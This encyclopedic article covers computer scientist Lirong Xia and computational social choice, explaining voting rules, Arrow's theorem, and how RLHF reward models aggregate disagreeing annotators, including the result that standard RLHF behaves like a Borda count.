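# Lirong Xia: computational social choice and AI alignment

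## Who is Lirong Xia, and what does his field study?

Lirong Xia is a professor of computer science at Rutgers University in New Jersey. His field, computational social choice, uses the tools of computer science to study how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. Elections are the obvious example, and Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Social Choice*, add city budgets that residents vote on, citizens' assemblies and the training of language models on human feedback. Training on feedback is a social choice problem because the people who give the feedback often disagree. It is also part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values.

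Xia has done little work on alignment. None of the 136 titles in his *Curriculum Vitae* contains the word, and his clearest involvement is a workshop he co-organized in 2024. He is connected to alignment mostly through his theoretical work, which overlaps with other people's alignment research in several places.

Xia earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004 and worked there as a research assistant until 2007. He then went to Duke University, where he earned a master's degree in economics and, in 2011, a doctorate in computer science under Vincent Conitzer, who later co-edited the field's handbook. He was next a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, hosted by David Parkes. He taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York, from July 2013 to August 2024. Since September 2024 he has been at Rutgers, where he is also deputy director of DIMACS, the Center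 for Discrete Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science. When he joined RPI, he told the institute that he wanted to "design computational systems to help people make decisions and express their preferences". As an example, he described having to assign presentation topics to graduate students. He expected some of them to choose tactically, so he designed a procedure that would still allocate the topics well.

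Xia's oldest line of research concerns votes on several connected issues at once, where the possible combinations soon become too many for anyone to rank. He also studies how hard it is to compute a false vote that benefits whoever casts it, and how often such a vote exists. In other work, he treats rankings as noisy data and fits random utility models to them, the subject of his 2019 book *Learning and Decision-Making from Rank Data*. Since 2020 he has used smoothed analysis to measure how likely voting paradoxes are when an adversary picks the circumstances and random noise then disturbs them. He also works on dividing goods and chores fairly.

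### Combining rankings

In social choice, an alternative is one of the options that people rank, such as a candidate in an election or a possible response of a language model. A preference profile is the collection of all participants' rankings. A voting rule is a function that takes a preference profile and returns a winner or a collective ranking. An axiom is a property that researchers want a voting rule to satisfy, such as never ranking b above a when everyone prefers a to b.

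Suppose five people rank three alternatives. Three rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. In head-to-head votes, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other alternative head-to-head. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a different method. Under the Borda rule, each person gives an alternative one point for every other alternative they rank below it, and the alternative with the highest total wins.

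| Alternative | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

So the Borda rule picks B, although a majority prefers A. Condorcet made this kind of objection in 1788 with his own example. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues give a simplified version in *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, in which eleven people vote on Peter, Paul and James. Peter beats each rival head to head, but Paul wins the Borda count.

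The right winner depends on what the vote is for. The case for A is that three of the five people would prefer it to any other winner. The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, while two people rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the Borda rule as rewarding broad acceptability, but also report the classic complaint that it can favor bland options over distinctive ones.

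There may be no Condorcet winner to choose. Suppose one person ranks A over B over C, a second B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. Each person's ranking is coherent, but whichever alternative the group picks, a majority prefers another.

Researchers in economics, mathematics and political science worked on such questions for decades before computer scientists did. According to Brandt and colleagues, computational social choice took shape only in the early 2000s. Its precursors include work from the late 1980s by John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick, who showed that computational difficulty can stop a voter from working out how to manipulate an election, but can also make some voting rules impractical to use.

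### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble with majority voting is an instance of something much more general. He considered a finite group of people, a fixed set of alternatives, and a ranking from each person, with ties allowed. Strength of preference plays no part, because Arrow saw no meaningful way to weigh one person's intensity of feeling against another's. The question is which procedures can turn every such profile into a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) has the conditions in their now usual form:

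- Unrestricted domain: the procedure accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, then x comes out above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the collective order of x and y is the same in both.

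Arrow's theorem states that no procedure meets all five when there are three or more alternatives. Pairwise majority voting fails social ordering, as the cycle shows. The Borda rule fails independence. In the five-person example, B loses if the two people who rank B over C over A move C to last place, so that they rank B over A over C. Nobody has changed their view of A against B, but A now scores 8 while B still scores 7, so the winner switches from B to A.

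A group is decisive in this proof if, whenever all its members rank x above y, the collective ranking does too. The whole population is decisive by weak Pareto. The first lemma shows that if a group can force its preference on one pair of alternatives when everyone else opposes it, it can force its preference on every pair.

A second lemma shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. To prove this, we split the group in two. The first part ranks a over b over c, the second ranks b over c over a, and everyone outside the group ranks c over a over b. This is the Condorcet cycle again, with blocs in place of individuals. Since both parts of the decisive group prefer b to c, b comes out above c. If a also comes out above c, the first part is decisive, because only it prefers a to c. Otherwise b must come out above a, and the second part is decisive, because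 only it prefers b to a. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

People disagree about how much this matters in practice. Some political theorists have read the theorem as proof that "the will of the people" is incoherent. Others answer that the conditions are too strict. Critics object to independence in particular, because people's views of a third option can carry information about the first two. Unrestricted domain is also very demanding. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting always gives a proper ranking if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the alternatives can be arranged in a line so that each person's liking for them falls steadily in either direction from a favorite. The five-person profile is single-peaked when the alternatives are ordered A, B, C.

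Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to collect more than rankings, such as grades or measured utilities. The theorem also establishes only that every rule fails on some profile. Much of Xia's later work studies whether such profiles are common or rare.

### Where disagreement enters the training of a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model on people's judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote the classic account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, on how they used RLHF at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A recent statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still presents InstructGPT's three training steps as typical.

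First, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate those answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to provide its human data.

In the second step, people compare the model's responses. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to a prompt, then split each ranking into 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a function r that gives each response a number meant to express how much people prefer it. Training fits the numbers so that the probability of a person preferring response y to response z is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). If the two rewards are equal, this probability is 50 percent, and if y's reward is one point higher, it is about 73 percent.

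The third step trains the language model to produce responses with a high reward, while a penalty keeps it close to the model from the first step. For each response y, the developers subtract β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) from the reward, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the new and old models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Halpern and colleagues warn that if the penalty is weak, even a small difference in reward can shift a lot of probability from one response to another, so a minor error in the second step can become a large one in the third.

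In the second step, the annotators who compare responses sometimes disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and usually only one of them compared a given pair of responses. The reward model gives each response a single score, so fitting it to everyone's comparisons resolves their disagreements even though no one chose a voting rule. Other developers collect several judgments on each pair and combine them by majority vote before training.

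Several researchers, Xia not among them, have worked out which voting rules these practices resemble. Baumeister and colleagues point to a result that standard RLHF is equivalent to a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues find that taking the majority label first leads instead to the Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by how many head-to-head votes they win. Both results hold under idealized conditions, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. Under these conditions, if A, B and C were responses and the five people were the annotators, standard RLHF would favor B, while taking the majority label first would favor A.

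This matters because most disagreement between annotators doesn't seem to come from carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Leaving aside cases where all the annotators saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found opposed preferences in 39 percent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. When they sorted samples of the disagreements by cause, length was the most frequent, and vague prompts, formatting and taste were also common. Errors played a part in 14 percent of the sampled cases in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. Three of the researchers agreed only moderately on how to sort the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain. The reward models they trained still favored one response about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where people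 agreed.

Whether that firmness is a fault depends on why developers ask annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case disagreement is just noise. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, and in the second case the spread of opinion is what developers want to measure. Or they may hold some authority as representatives of the public, and then how to combine their judgments becomes a question of fairness. The contrast is much older than AI. Brandt and colleagues recall that the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull saw voting as a way to discover who was truly the best candidate, for example for abbess of a monastery, whereas the Roman senator Pliny the Younger wrote about a vote among people with opposed interests.

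Laboratories now steer their models with written documents as well as human comparisons. Examples include the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Aggregation is still a problem with these documents, as Halpern and colleagues observe of constitutions, because someone has to decide which principles to include and what happens when two of them conflict.

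## What has he done and said about AI alignment?

On 26 July 2024, Xia and six other researchers held a workshop called "Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment" at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. In ICML's abstract for the workshop, the organizers argued that current alignment methods mostly rely on "highly questionable assumptions" about what human feedback means, such as that people are rational and that the population is homogeneous. On the workshop's website (2024), they added that researchers typically treat feedback as unbiased and often reuse simple models of it without asking whether those models suit the task.

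Social choice is relevant mainly to the assumption of homogeneity. If everyone wanted the same thing, combining their judgments would only require averaging out their mistakes. The organizers put computational social choice first among the outside disciplines they wanted to hear from, ahead of behavioral psychology and economics, and ICML's call for papers included preference aggregation among its topics. The four speakers were Ariel Procaccia, a social choice researcher at Harvard; Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT; Tracy Liu of Tsinghua University; and David Lindner of Google DeepMind. The panelists were Daniele Calandriello of Google DeepMind, Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR AI, Rin Metcalf Susa of Apple and David Krueger of the University of Cambridge.

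Two months earlier Procaccia and others, but not Xia, had written a paper that applies voting theory to reward models. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that learning a reward function is largely a problem of preference aggregation, so researchers can judge the methods by the axioms they satisfy. They also designed new methods with strong axiomatic guarantees.

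The workshop had no proceedings. Xia and six others jointly signed its description, which criticizes the standard assumptions, but it isn't clear from the statement which parts are his. He did not help organize the second edition, ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, in July 2025. Only Thomas Kleine Buening organized both. The new organizers no longer named social choice among the disciplines they were bringing together, though the program included a poster called "Selective Preference Aggregation" and a talk by Natasha Jaques on personalization and pluralistic alignment.

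### AI as a help to groups

Xia's own writing about AI is usually about how it can help people make decisions together. He gave a talk and published a short paper in 2017, both titled *Improving Group Decision-Making by Artificial Intelligence*. He explained his ideas that year to the Chinese technology site Leiphone, in an interview that a blogger reposted as *IJCAI 17 傑出青年科學家夏立榮博士* (2017). He said group decisions are hard because people's preferences conflict and often no option is best for everyone. Someone then has to balance overall efficiency against fairness, and defining those two is part of the problem. He said an intelligent system has to learn people's preferences from them and consider how the final decision will affect them.

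His main proposal was to automate the design of voting rules. Economists traditionally design a procedure for one setting, such as a presidential election or an auction. Xia thought this would be impractical once software was widely used to help with everyday decisions. Instead, the people in charge would state their fairness principles and other requirements, and a program would compute a rule that met them as far as possible. He had already published the paper *Designing Social Choice Mechanisms Using Machine Learning* in 2013, and he returned to AI and group decisions in 2022 with *Group decision making under uncertain preferences: powered by AI, empowered by AI*.

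He expected that the hardest part would be persuading people to use such rules, since people prefer procedures they fully understand. His group was therefore trying to generate simple, explainable rules. He also planned to begin with low-stakes decisions and move to more important ones as people got used to the idea. People at RPI were already using his group's open-source voting website, OPRA, to choose the best student poster and schedule office hours.

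In the same line of work, Xia later wrote *Learning to Design Fair and Private Voting Rules* (2022) with Farhad Mohsin, Ao Liu and two IBM researchers, Pin-Yu Chen and Francesca Rossi. The paper concerns learned voting rules that trade fairness against privacy. These goals can conflict because adding random noise, a common way to protect a vote, also makes the result a less reliable guide to what people want.

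In all of this work, Xia asked how software should combine the preferences of a group making a decision. That isn't alignment research in the usual sense, which is about how the AI system itself should behave. The two questions become similar when the decision is a moral one and a machine has to predict what people would choose.

### Who gets the life jacket?

Mohsin, Chen, Rossi and Xia studied such a case with Inwon Kang, then a student at RPI, in *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas* (2022). An airplane with several people on board is about to crash, and there is only one life jacket. The researchers asked 700 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who should get the jacket in different versions of this case, and kept the answers of 673. They described each passenger by age, gender, health, income, number of dependents, chance of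 survival without the jacket, and how much the jacket would improve that chance.

Each participant ranked the passengers in 17 scenarios. Twelve of these had two passengers, four had three and one had four, giving 30 pairwise comparisons per person. The best-known earlier dataset of this kind comes from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. It has millions of participants, but each made only about 14 comparisons and never saw more than two options at once.

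The researchers suspected that people use simple rules of thumb, such as "women and children first". They modeled these as lexicographic preferences, in which a person ranks the features by importance and decides whom to save by the first one on which two passengers differ. For example, someone who looks at age first and dependents second would ignore gender and save a middle-aged man with three dependents over a middle-aged woman with two, because they tie on age and he has more dependents.

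Mohsin and colleagues searched for the lexicographic rule that best matched each participant's choices. On average, it matched 79.8 percent of them. This is limited evidence for the hypothesis, because seven features allow more than 600,000 combinations of order and direction, and with only 30 comparisons some rule is likely to fit fairly well by luck. Predicting choices that the model has not seen is a better test. On that test, the lexicographic model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 64 or 65 percent for logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, and 50 percent for random guessing. The simple rules did nearly as well as the more complex models, but none of the models did very well.

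Participants also scored the importance of each feature directly, and these scores agreed only loosely with their choices. The correlation between the feature rankings from the scores and from the choices averaged 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. People tended to give gender and income low scores, yet the rules that best fitted many participants' choices ranked both above the chances of survival. Some of this gap may be noise, given how uncertain the fitted rules are. But it suggests that people can give different answers when asked for their principles than when asked to judge cases. This matters for AI developers, who now collect both kinds of answers.

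The researchers then tested how well the methods predicted group decisions. They had given 28 of the three-passenger scenarios to about 25 people each, and the four-passenger one to everybody. For each of these 29 scenarios, they predicted every participant's preferences from that person's other answers, applied a voting rule to the predictions, and checked whether the winner matched the winner of the real vote. The five learning methods were right in 34 to 62 percent of scenarios under plurality, where the alternative with the most first places wins, and in 38 to 62 percent under the Borda rule. Guessing among three passengers would be right a third of the time, so the weakest results are hardly better than chance. With only 29 scenarios, the differences between methods mean little.

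Every method did predict the winner of the four-passenger scenario under both rules. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that errors about individuals cancel out when 673 people vote. That is plausible if the errors are independent, but if a model's errors about many people run in the same direction, its prediction for the group would still be wrong. The result also comes from a single scenario, and Mohsin and colleagues caution that their participants don't represent any population. They write that people should never rely completely on AI for these choices, but that a system that correctly combined a population's preferences could help with a difficult decision.

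Unlike standard RLHF, which uses a single reward model, this procedure models each person separately and then combines their predicted preferences with a voting rule that the researchers chose openly. The drawback is that each person's model has little data to learn from, as the 62 percent accuracy shows.

### Learning preferences from conversation

Xia has also tried to spare people from having to rank options. In the 2017 interview he described a laboratory that RPI had set up with IBM, where a system would infer the preferences of people in a meeting from their speech, gestures and facial expressions. In 2021, Mohsin, Luo, Xia and colleagues presented *Making Group Decisions from Natural Language-Based Preferences*, which attempts to infer preferences from text. In their example, a family is choosing a college. The child likes one for its atmosphere, the father another for its low cost,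 and the mother a third because it is close to home.

The procedure first uses software to extract signs of preference from each comment, such as how positively the writer speaks of each college. A statistical model then turns these into probabilities, for instance a 70 percent chance that a person prefers Yale to Harvard. Finally, a voting rule combines the probabilities. Working out the result for every possible combination of rankings would take too long, so the researchers split each person's vote in proportion to the probabilities, giving 0.7 to Yale and 0.3 to Harvard. They proved that the winner of this fractional vote would, with high probability, also win if each person's ranking were drawn at random from the model.

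The first stage was the weak one. Mohsin and colleagues collected 53 discussions from College Confidential, a forum about college admissions, and correctly predicted the group's choice among three colleges in 53 to 61 percent of test cases. Tone is a poor guide to preference. When one parent wrote that a daughter had chosen Harvard over Yale but was happy with both offers, the software scored the comment as neutral toward both.

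*LLM-augmented Preference Learning from Natural Language* (Kang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023), which Xia also co-authored, tested GPT-4 and other large language models on 2,964 comparisons from the same forum. The task was to tell whether a comment favored one college, the other, or expressed no preference. GPT-4 was right about 76 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best earlier method and 61 percent for always answering "no preference." On single sentences, which are easier, an older specialized method still had slightly higher overall accuracy.

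Kang and colleagues used a language model to find out what people want, which is the reverse of RLHF, where people's preferences are used to train the model. They suggest building an AI agent that helps groups make decisions as a next step, and they warn that language models carry biases from their training.

Xia doesn't seem to have followed this up with work on language models or RLHF. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 18 items by him for 2024 and 2025, including preprints of papers that also appeared at conferences. They cover subjects such as absent voters, two-round elections, the division of chores and the privacy of votes, and no title mentions language models or human feedback. There appears to be no such paper from 2026 either. This may change, as Qishen Han, a doctoral student whom Xia co-advises at Rutgers, lists the overlap between language models and social choice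 among his interests. Xia also does not appear to have published any view on the dangers of advanced AI, or on pluralistic alignment, which means aligning an AI system with people who hold differing values without treating their disagreement as error.

### Can voting theory carry over to RLHF?

Vincent Conitzer, who supervised Xia's doctorate, led a 2024 position paper arguing that social choice should guide AI alignment when people's feedback conflicts. Xia was not a co-author, and his studying under Conitzer is not evidence that Xia agrees.

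Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, also want alignment researchers to learn from social choice, but argue that its results don't transfer directly. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the alternatives are all possible prompts and responses, and each annotator sees only a few. The annotators also may not represent the people who will use the model. Finally, an election has to produce a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged.

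Some axioms, such as the requirement that a rule avoid ties, therefore matter little when there is no single winner to pick. Dai and Fleisig also consider strategic voting less pressing in RLHF, because there are so many alternatives and the result is a set of scores.

Other axioms can be kept if they are restated. Dai and Fleisig describe each prompt-response pair by a list of numbers a, and each person by a list of weights θ, so that the person's reward for a is the weighted sum ⟨θ, a⟩. The voting rule becomes a function f that scores any such pair. Unanimity then requires f(a) to exceed f(b) by more than a margin ε whenever everyone's reward for a exceeds their reward for b by more than ε. This must hold even for responses and people absent from the training data.

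Dai and Fleisig's translation of the Condorcet condition requires f to score one option above another whenever its average reward across the population is higher by more than ε. They say this captures the idea of majority preference, but an average can go against the majority. If three people put a one point above b, and two people put b two points above a, most people prefer a, yet b is ahead by 0.2 points on average. With ε set to zero, the condition would require f to score b higher. It also compares how strongly different people feel, which Arrow's framework deliberately avoids.

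The objection applies to much of Xia's own theory, which typically assumes a fixed set of alternatives and complete rankings. The life jacket study is closer to the setting of RLHF, because its models describe passengers by their features and so can predict preferences about passengers whom nobody has ranked. Dai and Fleisig treat annotators as a sample from a wider population, which may contain groups with different preferences, and they cite papers that Xia wrote with his doctoral student Zhibing Zhao on statistical models of such populations.

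## How do his models of rankings bear on reward models?

Most of Xia's statistical work on rankings starts from the random utility model. Each alternative a has a hidden value θ(a), which is the same for everyone. A person perceives this value with random noise, independent for each alternative, and ranks the alternatives by their perceived values. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927, with normally distributed noise.

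The formulas are simplest if the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. The probability that a person prefers a to b is then

e^θ(a) / (e^θ(a) + e^θ(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(a) − θ(b))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The Plackett–Luce model extends it from pairs to whole rankings. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, explain it with a bag that holds one ball for each alternative. Ball a has the weight w(a) = e^θ(a). Someone draws the balls one by one, and each ball's chance of coming next is its share of the weight still in the bag. The order of drawing is the ranking. For three alternatives,

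P(a over b over c) = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b) + w(c)) × w(b) / (w(b) + w(c)).

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

The reward model in standard RLHF is a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward r(y) takes the place of the hidden value. As Halpern and colleagues explain, developers fit it by maximum likelihood, looking for the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable. Whenever an annotator prefers y to z, the training loss includes the term log(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. A neural network computes the reward from the text, so the model can also score responses that nobody has compared.

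Xia's papers on ranking models deal with elections, restaurants and sushi rather than language models, so most of their implications for reward models are inferences rather than claims he has made.

### Other kinds of noise

Human judgments may not follow the Gumbel distribution. In *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012) allowed noise from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal and Gumbel distributions. For most of these distributions there is no simple formula for the probability of a ranking, so they fitted the model by alternating between two steps. First they used the current estimates of the hidden values to simulate what each voter might have perceived, redrawing one perceived value at a time and keeping it between its neighbors in that voter's ranking. Then they re-estimated the hidden values from these simulated perceptions.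 With normal noise of a fixed spread, the new estimate for an alternative is the average of its simulated perceived values.

They proved two results for noise of a known shape, where only the hidden values must be estimated. The first requires the noise density to be log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward. The log-likelihood is then a concave function of the hidden values, so a search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best fit overall. Normal and Gumbel noise both qualify. The paper also lists Cauchy noise as an example, but the Cauchy density is not log-concave, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

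The second result is that, once one value is set to zero, the best-fitting values are finite exactly when, for every way of dividing the alternatives into two groups, at least one voter ranks some member of the first group above some member of the second. If everyone ranks the same alternative first, for example, raising its value always improves the fit. A reward model that could give each response any score would have the same problem with a response that won all its comparisons.

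Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared normal noise with the Plackett–Luce model on rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on votes from an election with 15 candidates. With samples of 50 rankings, normal noise fitted both datasets better, including on votes held back from the fitting. With 10 rankings, the results were inconclusive. The normal model could also adjust the spread of the noise for each alternative, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise's shape. The normal model was also slow, taking about 13 seconds per voter on the election data. With pairwise data, a developer could try other noise much more quickly by replacing the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry formula with another curve.

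### Splitting rankings into pairs

Xia and his co-authors also looked for faster methods, including rank-breaking, which splits each ranking into pairwise comparisons and fits the model to those. Xia applied it to the Plackett–Luce model in a 2013 paper with Azari Soufiani, William Chen and Parkes, and a 2014 paper extended it to models with symmetric noise.

The pairs from one ranking are not independent, because someone who ranks a over b and b over c must also rank a over c. So it isn't obvious that a method that treats the pairs as separate observations is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true values as the number of rankings grows. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, worked out which ways of splitting rankings into pairs are consistent when the method maximizes the combined likelihood of the pairs.

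To be consistent under the Plackett–Luce model, a method that compares the alternative in a given position with one ranked below it must compare it with all of those ranked below it, and give these comparisons equal weight. Comparing only each person's first choice with everything else is therefore consistent, but comparing only first with last is not. The bag of balls suggests why, since each draw is a contest between the ball that comes out and all those left behind, and leaving out some of the losers distorts the result. For symmetric noise such as the normal distribution, the only consistent way to split rankings is to use all pairs with equal weight.

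Using all pairs equally is therefore consistent in both cases, and OpenAI did this with its contractors' rankings when it trained InstructGPT. For the Plackett–Luce model, when Zhao and Xia weight all pairs equally, they maximize the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the pairs, as reward-model training does. They don't mention RLHF, but it seems reasonable to infer that their theorem supports this common practice. However, the theorem assumes that all the rankings come from a single set of hidden values, so that people differ only by noise.

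### Why a learned reward follows the Borda rule

Even when people differ by more than noise, the fitted rewards have a definite meaning. Under the idealized conditions described earlier, with unlimited data and unrestricted rewards, standard RLHF amounts to a Borda count. Suppose that, for a single prompt, developers draw both responses in each comparison at random from the same distribution. Let Borda(y) be the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a randomly drawn response, counting a comparison of y with itself as a tie. Then the best-fitting reward ranks the responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the central identity in the proof of this theorem to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the theorem for RLHF.

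The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) can't reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. Working this out gives

Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

The fitted model predicts each response's overall win rate correctly. Let f(t) be the average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(t − r(z))). This function is the same for every response and increases with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

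In the five-person example, three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. Only the differences between rewards matter, so A's reward can be set to zero. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are then about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
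| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the totals right, since A's two win rates add up to 120 percent in both columns. But it gets the individual win rates wrong, and incorrectly predicts that most people prefer B to A. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues use the same profile, with colors as the alternatives, and argue that a model should return the majority's choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the problem remains without a reward model, because direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, also follows the Borda count.

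If the Bradley–Terry model described the population, the response with the higher reward would also win the majority vote. The rewards and the majority vote conflict because no set of rewards can produce the shares in the middle column.

The way developers split rankings into comparisons can also decide the winner in such cases. If they kept only the comparisons that involve each person's first choice, A would beat B by 3 to 2 and C would never win, so C's reward would fall without limit. The fit would put A's reward ahead of B's by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Both ways of splitting are consistent when the Plackett–Luce model holds. When it doesn't, as here, choosing how to split rankings amounts to choosing a voting rule.

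### Populations made of several groups

A mixture model drops the assumption that everyone shares the same hidden values. The population consists of k groups, where group j makes up a share α(j) of the people and has its own Plackett–Luce model. The probability of a ranking R is then

P(R) = α(1) · P₁(R) + … + α(k) · P_k(R).

Zhao and colleagues asked whether the groups can be recovered from data. A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different probabilities for the data, apart from swapping the names of the groups. If a model isn't identifiable, even unlimited data may not be enough to recover the true groups. Zhao and colleagues proved that a model with k groups is not identifiable with 2k − 1 or fewer alternatives. A model with two groups therefore needs at least four alternatives, and they proved that four are enough.

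Groups that value B and C equally show why three alternatives are too few. From such a group's rankings, we can learn only how often A comes first, second and third. These shares add up to one, so two numbers describe the group, and we can draw it as a point in a plane. As A's weight varies, the point moves along a curve. A mixture of two groups lies on the straight line between their points, and where two such lines cross, two different populations produce the same rankings.

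Putting numbers into their proof gives an example, with weights that add up to one:

- In the first population, 20 percent of people give A, B and C weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and 80 percent give them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
- In the second population, 70 percent give them weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and 30 percent give them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

Both populations rank A first 52 percent of the time, second 29.3 percent and third 18.7 percent, and each of the six possible rankings is as common in one population as in the other. But the first population contains a minority that likes A least, while both groups in the second like A best. It is therefore impossible to tell from rankings of these three alternatives, however many are collected, whether the minority exists.

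An earlier study fitted four groups to votes for five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted them as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues pointed out that a model with four groups is not identifiable with five candidates, so quite different blocs might fit the votes equally well. They did not show that such alternative blocs exist.

They also proved a more encouraging result, that the model is generically identifiable for up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! groups when there are m alternatives and m is at least six. Generically identifiable means that parameters chosen at random would almost never be exceptions to identifiability. Ten alternatives, for example, allow 24 groups.

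### What can a few comparisons reveal?

Annotators rarely rank every alternative. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, studied data in which people rank only their top l₁ alternatives, or only sets of up to l₂ alternatives. They proved that k groups are not identifiable if l₁ + l₂ is at most 2k − 1. With pairwise comparisons alone, l₁ is 0 and l₂ is 2, so even two groups are not identifiable. With at least four alternatives, two groups are identifiable if people rank their top three, if the data include rankings of every set of four, or if the data combine top-two rankings with pairwise comparisons.

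For example, suppose half the annotators prefer response A to any other response 80 percent of the time, the other half do so 20 percent of the time, and everyone is indifferent among the rest. Every comparison then splits evenly, as it would if all the annotators chose at random.

Such coincidences are unusual. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that two Bradley–Terry groups are generically identifiable, so pairwise data may often be enough in principle to recover both groups. But this result assumes that each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and it does not establish how many comparisons developers would need.

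Without such a model, much less can be inferred from annotators' choices. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a single pair of responses and annotators who must choose one anonymously. An even split could mean that each person is choosing at random, that there are two firm camps, or that nobody has a preference. They proved that anonymous choices can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same person twice helps because members of firm camps repeat their answers, while people who choose at random contradict themselves half the time. Letting annotators decline to choose reveals how many have no preference. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data, and the method assumes that the two answers are independent apart from the person's stable views, so an annotator who remembers the first answer would look more decided than they are.

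Together these results suggest that splitting rankings has a drawback that doesn't arise when everyone shares the same values. Rankings of four or more responses can contain enough information to identify two groups. When developers split them into an anonymous pool of pairs, they lose the record of which judgments came from the same person, and with it much of the evidence that groups exist. Keeping the rankings whole, or at least recording who made each comparison, would preserve that evidence.

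A practical difficulty remains, because each prompt has its own responses and few annotators see any given prompt. Researchers would have to combine evidence across prompts, using features that different responses share. In *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020) developed mixtures that use such features and studied when they are identifiable. Others have since applied mixtures to alignment. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO by Chidambaram and colleagues that infer hidden types of annotators and train a policy for each.

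### Learning preferences and choosing an outcome

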